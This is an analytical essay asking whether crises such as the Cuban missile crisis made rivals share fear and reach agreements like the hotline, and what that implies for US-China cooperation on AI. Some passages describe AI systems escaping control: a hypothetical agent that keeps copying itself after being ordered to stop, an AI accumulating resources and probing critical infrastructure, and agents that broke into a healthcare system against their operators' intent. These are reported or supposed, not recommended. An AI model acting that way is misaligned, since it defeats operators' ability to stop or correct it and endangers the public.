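# Crises and near misses as a source of shared fear between rivals, from Cuba to AI

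## What it means for rivals to share a sense of danger

Rival governments sometimes act together against a hazard that threatens them both while still competing over nearly everything else. In the best-known case, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear arsenals against each other during the Cold War, but leaders on both sides also came to worry that a technical fault or a misread signal might start a war neither wanted. Governments and researchers now ask whether the United States and China could cooperate on artificial intelligence in a similar way.

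Two rivals have a *shared sense of danger* when both fear the same hazard and each believes that the other's fear is real. The belief matters because a government that takes a danger seriously, but suspects its rival of only pretending to, has good reason to stay wary of it.

### Warnings before Cuba

By 1962 there had been years of warnings about accidental war, several of them from the American and Soviet governments. The Soviet Union made the first proposal for specific safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, according to the official American history that accompanies the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). Experts discussed the subject in Geneva in 1958 without conclusive results.

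In 1958 President Eisenhower's military advisers had pressed on him the need to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be heading for the United States. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, he reflected that Soviet leaders might think the same way and mistake an American overflight for the start of a nuclear war. Moscow raised a similar concern on 18 April, when it asked the Security Council for urgent measures against flights by nuclear-armed American aircraft towards Soviet frontiers. The United Nations catalogues its letter as *Complaint of the representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. In October Iklé (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, proposed in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* that nuclear weapons be fitted with locks, and with sensors that would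 keep a warhead from firing without authorisation.

Thomas Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) asked how an accident could turn into a war. The essay mentioned hints from Khrushchev and his colleagues that a meteor might look like a missile on a radar screen, but argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An alarm is dangerous because each side sees a large advantage in striking first and knows that the other sees it too. Each may then strike only because it expects the other to strike for the same reason. If striking an hour sooner brought no advantage, a government could wait for better evidence. Air Force Magazine reprinted the essay that December, bringing the argument to the service that flew the bombers.

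The public debate was less confident. Goldstein and Miller wrote in their 1962 article *Accidental War* that "there are no experts on Accidental War," only people who read newspapers and RAND reports with more or less imagination. They cited 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear detonation. They also repeated a New York Times report from that April, in which the commander of America's strategic bombers and missiles said he had not alerted the president because he suspected a signal failure in the attack-warning system.

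By July 1962, three months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had both formally proposed better communications between their leaders, but they still had no direct line. The United States had put forward a draft disarmament treaty in April that included "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government. The Soviet Union added improved communications between heads of government to its own draft in July, though only as an inseparable part of a programme for general and complete disarmament. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) traces the idea of such a link back to at least 1958. The line opened on 30 August 1963, ten months after the crisis. It ran on teletype machines and telegraph circuits, so the obstacle can hardly have been technical.

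### Terms

A *crisis* is a confrontation in which leaders on both sides believe that war or disaster may be close. Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed this in October 1962, during their confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, whether or not anyone noticed at the time. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile launch, and the warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer in command, Stanislav Petrov, had a hunch that the alarm was false, as *5 Cold War Close Calls* recounts. The alarm was not a crisis, because Americans learned of it only years later. A crisis can also be a near miss, and Miller calls the Cuban crisis one.

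A *war scare* is a period when one side fears attack, whether or not the other intends one. The usual example is the Soviet fear of an American first strike in 1983, though historians dispute how strong that fear was.

A *hotline* is a permanent, direct and secure link between two governments for emergencies. The original Washington-Moscow hotline carried typed messages by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

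A *confidence-building measure* lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons or technology. In 1971, the two superpowers agreed to use the hotline to notify each other of missile launches and other military activity that might look like an attack. *Arms control* limits what weapons the parties may test, build or deploy. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

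The term "arms control" has never been used consistently. The White House (1963) announced the hotline as a step forward in "arms control and disarmament", and Miller counts it as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. A narrower sense, covering only agreements that limit weapons, is more useful here because the hotline limited none. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, makes the same distinction for AI. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. It would restrain neither country's AI development and has no verification or enforcement, so Lonergan judges it as a confidence-building measure.

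*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. An example would be an AI agent that kept copying itself to outside computers after its operators ordered it to stop, and whose copies they could not find. The term does not cover cases where people do harm with a system that follows their instructions, or where a commander delegates a decision to a machine that then works as designed.

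American and Chinese statements about AI risk do not clearly separate these hazards. The Chinese account of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, included a promise of joint work against "misuse and abuse" of AI and a statement that AI must stay under human control. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two governments could agree to that without either fearing that a system might escape its operators. It is therefore still unclear whether they fear the same hazard, which is a separate question from whether each believes the other.

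### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Knowledge is *private* when only one side has it, as with Petrov's alarm. It is *mutual* when both sides have it, even if neither realises that the other does. It is *common* when both sides have it, each knows that the other has it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know about the delay and yet think that nobody else does. Once one of them mentions it aloud, each student knows that the others know, and that they know that everyone knows, even though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

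An invented example shows why this matters to rivals. Two governments each choose whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. Each government's payoffs are as follows:

| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | +3 | −7 |
| Race | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability, in a government's estimate, that its rival will show restraint. The expected value of the government's own restraint is then 3*p* − 7(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 7, and the value of racing is 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the government is more than 70% sure that its rival will show restraint too.

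Now a confidential report convinces both governments of the danger. Neither knows how the other reacted, and each sees only a 40% chance that the other took the report seriously. A government that dismissed it would race, so *p*, the chance that the other side holds back, is at most 0.4, and the expected payoff from restraint is at most −3. Both therefore race, and each gets 0 instead of the 3 that mutual restraint would have brought.

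Suppose both governments watch the same alarming event instead of reading a report, and each knows that the other is watching. They learn no more about the danger than they would have from the report, but each now sees an 80% chance that the other took it seriously and will hold back. Restraint is then worth 10 × 0.8 − 7, or +1, so both restrain.

The 80% confidence must also hold for what each government believes about the other's beliefs. If one government is 80% sure that its rival was frightened, but thinks the rival is only 40% sure that it was frightened too, it expects the rival to race and will race as well. This is why it matters that each side saw the other watching. Real governments could never be certain at every level, but game theorists have developed weaker notions, such as common belief, for cases where strict common knowledge seems impossible. The event also doesn't make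 restraint inevitable. If each side expects the other to race regardless of what it has seen, both will race, and neither will have a reason to change course alone.

Much also depends on the bottom row of the table, where racing gains nothing extra against a rival who holds back. If that 0 were +5, each government would do better by racing whatever the other did. No amount of shared fear would then be enough unless it also changed the payoffs, and the two would need a way to check and enforce a bargain. David Hume described a similar problem in 1740, with two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose crop ripens first has no reason to return the favour. Both can see this, so neither helps. Some American rhetoric about AI suggests payoffs of this kind, such as Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Lonergan quotes.

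The warnings before 1962 fit the example only in part, because many of them were public. A public warning makes a danger common knowledge only among people who believe the speaker, and the superpowers had little reason to believe each other. An American official could read the Soviet complaint of 1958 as an attempt to ground American bombers. A Soviet official could read Kennedy's proposals of 1961, which included observation posts at air bases and additional inspection, as an attempt to look inside a closed country. On this reading, both governments had declared the danger, but neither could be sure that the other meant it. Miller explains the failed talks before 1962 more simply, saying that Moscow and Washington saw different risks and wanted different things. If that is right, they lacked a common danger to fear, as well as confidence that the other side was afraid.

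### Timeline

The dates of the hotline and its upgrades come from Miller and the official American history. Fudan University (2026) gives the dates of Trump's 2026 visit to China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) covers the first talks, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) covers the September agreement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
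| 18 April 1958 | Soviet letter to the Security Council on nuclear-armed flights |
| 15 October 1958 | Iklé's RAND memorandum |
| 25 September 1961 | Kennedy's disarmament programme at the United Nations |
| 18 April 1962 | US draft treaty with rapid communications between leaders |
| 16 July 1962 | Soviet amendments on the same subject |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 12 December 1962 | US working paper proposing a direct link |
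| 5 April 1963 | Soviet acceptance |
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline memorandum |
| 5 August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 30 August 1963 | Hotline in operation |
| 30 September 1971 | Agreements on nuclear accidents and a satellite hotline |
| June 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War |
| 26 September 1983 | Petrov's false alarm |
| November 1983 | Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear command exercise |
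| 17 July 1984 | Agreement to add facsimile to the hotline |
| 8 December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty |
| 1988 | Further agreement to modernise the hotline |
| 16 November 2024 | US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons use |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump's state visit to China |
| September 2026 | First AI dialogue under the US–China trade talks |
| 26 September 2026 | Announcement of the US–China incident channel |
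| 19 November 2026 | Trump's rejection of global AI regulation; Xi's call for safety cooperation |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent's account of the agreement on military AI |

The two presidents' positions on 19 November, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), do not look much like a shared sense of danger. Yet the United States and China had already agreed on an incident channel without first going through anything like the Cuban crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should make a habit of talking before such a crisis comes.

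Whether that advice is realistic depends partly on whether crises and near misses led the United States and the Soviet Union to make their agreements on preventing accidental war, or whether they would have made them anyway. It also depends on whether the United States and China must live through a visible AI near miss before each fears loss of control and believes that the other fears it too, or whether something less dangerous can bring them to that point.

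## Three views of what crises do

Political scientists disagree about how much crises and near misses contributed to the superpowers' agreements, and writers on AI now disagree along the same lines. Three views recur. On the *fear view*, only a crisis makes rivals share a sense of danger, because leaders do not change course until they have felt afraid themselves. On the *window view*, a crisis opens a *policy window*, a short period in which governments can adopt a proposal that had been stuck. What they adopt depends on what somebody has already prepared. On the *luck view*, learning from near misses is unreliable and sometimes dangerous, because people who escape disaster tend to credit their own skill. Several of the writers below lend support to more than one view.

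### Fear at the brink

The political scientist Michael Cohen argues in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017) that new nuclear powers often become more aggressive, and that they moderate as their leaders learn how dangerous nuclear threats are. NIICE's review of the book attributes the early aggression to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Leaders who remember threats that worked will keep making them until they have a frightening crisis to remember.

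An earlier article, Cohen's *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015), draws on experiments in which people who had just seen frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks, then took fewer risks than people who had not. People become more careful if they believe they have some control over the source of their fear, but change much less if they believe they have none or total control. Leaders in a nuclear crisis have partial control, because they can back down or press on but cannot dictate what the other side does. Cohen argues that a leader who has expected nuclear destruction within hours or days will afterwards avoid any policy that seems likely to lead to another such crisis, and that no amount of reading about the danger has the same effect.

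Khrushchev is the main example. From 1959 Soviet missiles could reliably reach the United States, and in the next three years he pressed the West over Berlin and sent missiles to Cuba. According to Cohen, he did not fear imminent nuclear war until President Kennedy announced the naval quarantine of Cuba on 22 October 1962. Eight days later he told the president of Czechoslovakia, "We were truly on the verge of war." After that he sent no more missiles to Cuba, put up with the Western presence in Berlin and offered concessions in the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban. Cohen finds the same pattern in Mao after the border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, and in Pakistan's Pervez Musharraf after a ten-month military standoff with India in 2001–02. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict had risen from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, but by 2012 they had fallen almost to their level before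 1990.

Cohen argues that rival explanations are weaker. The military balance hardly changed when these leaders became cautious, and no defence could have stopped Khrushchev from issuing another ultimatum. Nuclear weapons were present before and after each crisis, so they cannot explain the change. But the argument relies on a handful of cases and on an emotion that Cohen admits is hard to measure. The leaders also faced other pressures. Musharraf came under heavy American pressure after September 2001, months before the moment of fear that Cohen dates to May 2002.

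The argument also doesn't show that each side knew the other was afraid, which the fear view requires. A frightened Khrushchev could have become more cautious without believing that Kennedy was frightened too. The best evidence for fear on both sides is in Miller's history of hotlines. Messages took hours to arrive during the crisis, and at one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. Miller writes that both leaderships were "chastened" afterwards, and that the idea of a direct link, which had got nowhere in 1958, was suddenly "both appealing and feasible". Like the governments in the earlier payoff example, they had watched the same event, and each had seen the other step back from it.

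Joseph Nye supports this view with more reservations. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), he found that the degree of learning varied across five areas of the superpowers' nuclear relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of control, proliferation, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), he described learning as "often lumpy and discontinuous", since large organisations often learn from crises and other major events, such as Berlin and particularly Cuba. But he also wrote that crises are not the only way to learn, because rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can discover the value of cooperation through repetition, and early steps make later ones easier.

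Khrushchev's recollections, which Nye quotes, offer a small test of whether knowledge of nuclear weapons is enough to make a leader cautious. When he became First Secretary of the Communist Party in 1953 and learned the facts about these weapons, he could not sleep for several days. Then he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons", and slept again. Although the facts had frightened him badly, he was still willing to take nuclear risks nine years later, when he sent missiles to Cuba. On Cohen's account, the crisis of October 1962 ended that willingness.

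The fear view therefore predicts that warnings and studies will do little to change rivals' policies, and that restraint will follow soon after leaders have feared for their countries' survival. For AI, it predicts talks and joint statements but no serious limits until an incident frightens leaders in Washington and Beijing at the same time. Nye reported a similar view of computer security from a conference participant, who concluded that "something bad will have to happen" before markets priced the risk properly.

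Some of the best evidence for this pessimism about AI comes from people who do not want to wait for a crisis. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when Biden and Xi declared in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan writes that hardly any reasonable person would dispute this, but the statement took more than a year to negotiate. The Channel 4 journalist Siobhan Kennedy reports in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that the Chinese regard American AI executives' warnings of human extinction as self-serving and as an attempt to hold China back. It did not help that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, combined a recent warning with a plea to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. If both governments could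 see an incident for themselves, they would not have to rely on the executives' warnings.

Cohen's condition about control makes the prediction less certain for AI than for nuclear weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each order their own forces to hold back, but an American president alarmed by an AI incident would have to restrain several competing private companies, which, as Sullivan notes, drive the technology's development in the United States. A president who felt that nothing could stop AI, or that the companies had it fully under control, might be frightened briefly and then continue as before.

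### Prepared proposals

The window view comes from the study of domestic politics. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked how issues in health and transport came to the US government's attention, and described three largely independent streams. Officials notice problems through crises, statistics and complaints. Specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for years and sometimes before anyone has found a problem for them to solve. Politics changes separately, through elections, new administrations and shifts in public mood. When a problem becomes pressing or the politics changes, a window opens, and people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to attach their proposal to the problem before attention moves on. A crisis can therefore put a problem on the government's agenda without determining what the government does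 about it.

Rivals face an extra difficulty because both must be ready at the same time. If each government were receptive to a proposal in one month out of ten, independently of the other, both would be receptive in only one month out of a hundred. An election opens a window in one country, but a confrontation such as the Cuban missile crisis can open one in both. This may be a reason why crises matter more between rivals than inside a single country.

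On the window view, much of the credit for what was agreed in 1963 belongs to people who had been at work before October 1962. Both sides' draft treaties already called for better communications, so the United States needed less than two months after the crisis to propose a direct link separately from the rest of the treaty. Miller quotes Schelling's remark that such links may not exist "unless somebody has thought to provide them." If the window view is right, agreements that follow a crisis should resemble documents written before it, and a crisis should produce little if nobody has a proposal ready. Some agreements should also come without a crisis, when a summit or a new leader opens the window.

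For AI, this view supports setting up hotlines and notification agreements before a crisis. Christian Ruhl wrote in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), published in the online magazine Lawfare, that the two countries cannot "afford to wait for the AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis." They could set up a new hotline, or agree to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones, a 1998 link between the two capitals and a 2008 military link. They could also copy the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement and notify each other of large AI training runs or new military systems that use AI.

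Ruhl describes two situations in which such a line might be needed. In one, an American autonomous weapon loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the weapon's actions are unintended. In the other, Beijing learns that an advanced AI system in a third country has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to work together, with no time to design a channel.

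Kelly and colleagues make a similar case for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that is also trying to build a resilient global system for crisis communications. They point out that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi's September summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, had seen a narrow opening in the return of official talks after a two-year gap. In her view, each side should understand the other's fears well enough to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. As an obstacle, she cited a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI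 safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes much further than talks and proposes that the two presidents sign a treaty now, with restrictions that would take effect only if AI models came too close to posing a global threat.

On this view, Sullivan's experience is a reason to start drafting before an AI incident. He spent more than a year negotiating one sentence about nuclear weapons, so governments that start after an incident may still be drafting when public attention has moved on.

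One objection to the window view is that it can explain anything, because a window is easy to recognise once a proposal has gone through it and much harder to identify beforehand. Having the machinery also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Ruhl acknowledges that Beijing ignored its crisis lines in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, and takes this as a further reason to build a habit of using them. But his model is the habit that, in his words, "the Cuban missile crisis built", which gives the fear view some support.

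### Luck mistaken for control

Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear weapons, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from survival. In an interview with Columbia University (2022), he described a "false sense of confidence" among people who take the absence of unwanted nuclear explosions as proof that governments fully controlled the weapons. He said that in key instances, factors beyond anyone's control prevented an explosion. Petrov's hunch in 1983 seems to be an example, since much depended on who happened to be on duty. Pelopidas's article *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) reviews research on the limits of predicting and controlling nuclear crises and examines three failures to learn from them. It uses France as its main case because some sources of overconfidence are particularly acute there.

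Surviving a few near misses is only weak evidence that safeguards work, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that existing safeguards make near misses harmless and a 50% chance that each near miss carries a 10% risk of disaster. Five near misses then pass without disaster. Even if the risk were 10% each time, there would be a 59% chance of this (0.9⁵), so the official's confidence in the safeguards should rise only to 63% (1 ÷ 1.59). Anyone who treats each escape as proof that the safeguards work will be far more confident than that.

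Organisations can make the error worse. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how those in charge of American nuclear weapons explained away their own accidents, so leaders may never hear the lesson.

The argument also affects how long we should expect fear to last. On Cohen's account, fear changes behaviour only while leaders believe that their control is partial. If Pelopidas is right, every crisis that ends well makes it easier for them to believe that they have full control. Cohen expects a frightened leader's successors to be cautious too, since they will probably have lived through the same crisis, but that can hold for only a generation or so. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, finds that complacency has replaced the fear leaders felt in 1962.

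The luck view thus predicts that near misses will often leave people more confident, and that any caution they produce will wear off. The view is bleaker when applied to AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would get no second chance against a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are. Any AI disaster that humanity survived would almost certainly involve a much weaker system, and the public might misread it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask governments to let them speed up work on AI for pandemic defence.

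Rivals have sometimes learned something useful from near misses, though. According to Nye, American and Soviet beliefs about the command of nuclear weapons and the risk of escalation grew more alike as both governments experienced false alarms and accidents. The Cuban crisis also exposed how slowly the two governments exchanged messages, and the hotline fixed that. A defender of the luck view can answer that slow messages were the easiest fault to see and fix, and that fixing them may have encouraged leaders to think they could manage the next crisis too.

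### Where the views part

The fear view and the window view differ most clearly over the agreements of 1963. By April 1963 Moscow no longer insisted on general disarmament as a condition for a hotline. Graham Allison, writing in the Arms Control Association's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, credits the crisis with both the hotline and Kennedy's conviction that the two sides needed mutual constraints. Fear would explain Moscow's change, but so might the American offer, which no longer tied the hotline to a disarmament treaty. The result may also have depended on who was president. Scientific American's *Threats of War, Chances for Peace* attributes the test ban to Kennedy's "political vision and dexterity". If so, a less able leader could have gone through the same crisis without securing an agreement.

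Historians also dispute whether there was a real war scare in 1983. The fear view gains a second major case only if Soviet leaders truly feared attack, American leaders came to believe it, and American policy changed as a result. If the Soviet alarm was mostly propaganda, the better relations of the later 1980s need another explanation. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 is an obvious candidate, and in Kingdon's scheme it would be a window that politics opened without a crisis.

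Some evidence suggests that reports and research can bring rivals to the same belief without a crisis. Nye describes how the two governments learned what nuclear war would do from weapons tests and modelling, particularly after the invention of the hydrogen bomb, while having little contact with each other on the subject. They also found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and began to cooperate on it in the mid-1960s, well before they limited their own arsenals. But Nye separates agreement in belief from cooperation, and puts the gap between them at more than two decades. The fright of 1962 may also have helped with what came after it. Even if knowledge alone would eventually have led to cooperation, two decades is a long time to wait with AI, where the technology changes within months.

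Cohen and Pelopidas seem to disagree about what people learn from a near miss, perhaps because they are describing different people. Cohen's evidence is about individual leaders who spent days expecting catastrophe. The accidents Sagan describes happened inside large organisations, often without a president's knowledge, and the staff involved had careers and budgets to protect. A crisis could frighten a head of government while staff below kept explaining away their organisations' faults. AI incidents so far have looked more like accidents inside an organisation than a confrontation between presidents, which is a reason to expect the kind of learning Sagan describes.

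The newest of these disputes is whether AI has already had its near miss. In September 2026, Siobhan Kennedy reports, Australia's government disclosed that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the country's healthcare system in June and come close to private medical records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agents "took actions we did not intend". The incident falls far short of Cohen's standard, because no leader expected destruction within days and neither rival was the victim. The window view requires only that an incident be alarming enough to move a proposal that is already waiting, and Washington and Beijing did agree on their incident channel that September. But their officials had already been discussing a notification system, so the timing alone cannot show that the incident led to the agreement.

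The experts Siobhan Kennedy interviewed worried mainly about a misunderstanding. Zilan Qian, of the think tank GovAI, asked what would happen if the next incident were an American AI agent hacking a Chinese website, and said that each side needed a way to convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, said it would be "really terrifying" not to know whether a model had malfunctioned or a government had acted deliberately. A hotline can help prevent such misunderstandings, as the one set up in 1963 was meant to. But a government can fear being blamed for its AI, or misreading a rival's, and still be confident that it could stop its own systems.

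## Whether the Cuban missile crisis produced the hotline and the test ban

Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters during the Cuban missile crisis but had no direct line for sending them, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010). Embassy staff had to translate, encode and telegraph the confidential letters. When that took too long, the two leaders turned to the radio and the press.

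### Letters by telegraph and radio

Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, offered on 26 October to send no more arms to Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade it. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the State Department passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so the letter took about eleven and a half hours to reach the White House. The embassy dated its telegram 7 p.m., little more than two hours after the delivery, so most of the delay came after the embassy had started sending the translation.

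Foy Kohler, the American ambassador, recalled a week of translating, encoding and dispatching "a dozen major communications between the two capitals". Mullins quotes his account in *Embassy Moscow* and adds that the White House told the embassy nothing about the missiles for the first six days of the thirteen-day crisis.

By 27 October Khrushchev feared an invasion of Cuba. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts that his colleagues had his next letter read out on Soviet radio at 5 p.m. Moscow time (10 a.m. in Washington) instead of waiting for it to be translated and telegraphed. Khrushchev had sent the two letters a day apart, but Kennedy received them less than thirteen hours apart. Kennedy's advisers were still working out how to answer the first when they heard the second, in which Khrushchev also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

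Radio was fast, but anyone could listen. Kennedy was willing to give up the obsolete missiles in Turkey, but didn't want America's allies to see him trade them away under threat. His brother Robert therefore promised their removal privately to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Dobrynin had no quick and secure way to report the offer. According to Awesome Stories' *The Secret Deal*, he had to call Western Union, the telegraph company, which sent a messenger on a bicycle.

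Kennedy also used publicity. He gave the press his reply of 27 October on the evening he sent it, according to the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962). When Khrushchev announced over the radio the next day that he would withdraw the missiles, Kennedy answered before he had received the official text.

These letters are also the best evidence that the crisis gave both leaders a shared sense of danger. Khrushchev wrote on 26 October that he saw Kennedy as "not devoid of a sense of anxiety for the fate of the world". He compared the two of them to men pulling on the ends of a knotted rope, who might tighten the knot until nobody could untie it. Kennedy replied two days later that he thought both of them had been aware that "events could have become unmanageable" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman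 Khrushchev*, 1962).

Leaders write such things to bargain as well as to confide. In the same letter of 26 October, Khrushchev insisted that every weapon in Cuba was defensive, which Kennedy had no reason to believe. But both men then made concessions. Khrushchev publicly withdrew the missiles, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly gave up the missiles in Turkey. Such concessions give a rival better evidence of fear than letters alone.

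### An old idea for a direct line

According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine Parade, first suggested a direct link with Moscow to officials in Washington in 1958. In 1960 Gorkin published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev asking, "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" He also raised the idea with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both were interested.

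Interest from both leaders was not enough to produce a hotline. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, advised him to propose a telephone line when he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, but nobody brought it up. The State Department took the idea more seriously that July, during a confrontation over Berlin, and Khrushchev privately repeated that he liked it. Both governments made formal proposals in 1962, but put them inside drafts for general and complete disarmament, which neither expected to sign soon.

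After the Cuban crisis, the Americans separated the hotline proposal from that package. Their working paper of 12 December 1962 covered several ways to reduce the risk of war, which they said governments could adopt together or separately, according to the official history in FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. They wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultation. The Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963.

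Moscow's acceptance of the hotline surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. Miller takes this from the memoirs of Mason Willrich, who drafted the instructions for the American negotiators. The memoirs are useful evidence of what Americans expected, but Willrich could only infer why Moscow had changed its mind. According to a newspaper report from that week, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the two governments agreed that the link would guard against war by accident or miscalculation. They signed the memorandum eleven weeks after the acceptance and had the line working ten weeks after that.

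The crisis, then, explains the timing of the hotline much better than its design. Little in the December paper's proposal for a link was new, but each government now treated the link as worth having by itself. Other developments of the period don't explain this change well, since neither worry about radioactive fallout nor better satellites gave anyone a reason to want a teletype circuit. A hotline also didn't require either side to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, so even a moderate increase in fear could have been enough.

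Other governments soon wanted hotlines too. Britain hinted in April 1963 that it would like to take part, but the Americans showed little enthusiasm. In May 1964 a British member of parliament, Ernest Fernyhough, told the prime minister that Cuba had shown both powers that a few seconds might decide the world's fate. He thought many Britons would rather be connected to the hotline than have a place at the top table (Hansard, 1964). Egilsson argues in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* that governments have increasingly valued such lines more for prestige than for their use in a crisis.

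### The teletype link

Although Rusk had suggested a telephone, the two governments chose written messages. They worried that leaders on a call might speak in anger, phrase something badly or depend on a hurried interpreter. A typed message gave the recipient time to read carefully and consider an answer. The red telephone of films and cartoons never existed. The line had no voice channel, and its American end was in the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

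Each government wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient. The agreement's annex, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), required each side to give the other four sets of equipment. American machines in Moscow printed messages in English, and Soviet machines in Washington printed them in Russian. The sender encrypted each message with a punched tape of random characters, and the recipient needed a copy of the tape to read it. Each government delivered its tapes to the other's embassy in its own capital. This method let them communicate without revealing the secret codes they used elsewhere.

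A hotline message took a few minutes to arrive, and staff then had to decode and translate it. On 30 August 1963 the Americans sent the first test message, the "quick brown fox" sentence followed by the ten digits, which together used every letter and number on the machine. Operators tested the line every day afterwards.

### The war of June 1967

The Arms Control Association records that the Americans used the hotline when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963. Its first serious test came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. The Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria, the United States was close to Israel, and both superpowers had warships in the Mediterranean. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages over it in six days.

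Simon and Simon compared these messages with the hotline's original purpose. The record was mixed. Nobody used the line between 12 May and 4 June, as war approached and a warning might have done the most good. Kosygin's first message, on 5 June, had little urgency and could have been sent by ordinary means a few hours later without arriving too late. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted it before the fighting began.

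The following day, the Soviet government took longer to send a message than the hotline took to carry it. Soviet leaders seem to have settled on the message during a meeting that ended at about 3 a.m., but did not send it for ten hours. By the time Johnson's answer reached Moscow, the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations were already negotiating. Soviet diplomats in New York were waiting for new instructions, and a deputy foreign minister eventually telephoned them on an open line to say the instructions were coming.

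The line worked as its designers had hoped on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. American planes flying to help the ship could have looked like an intervention in the war, so Johnson explained the situation to Kosygin, who had not yet heard about the attack. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt.

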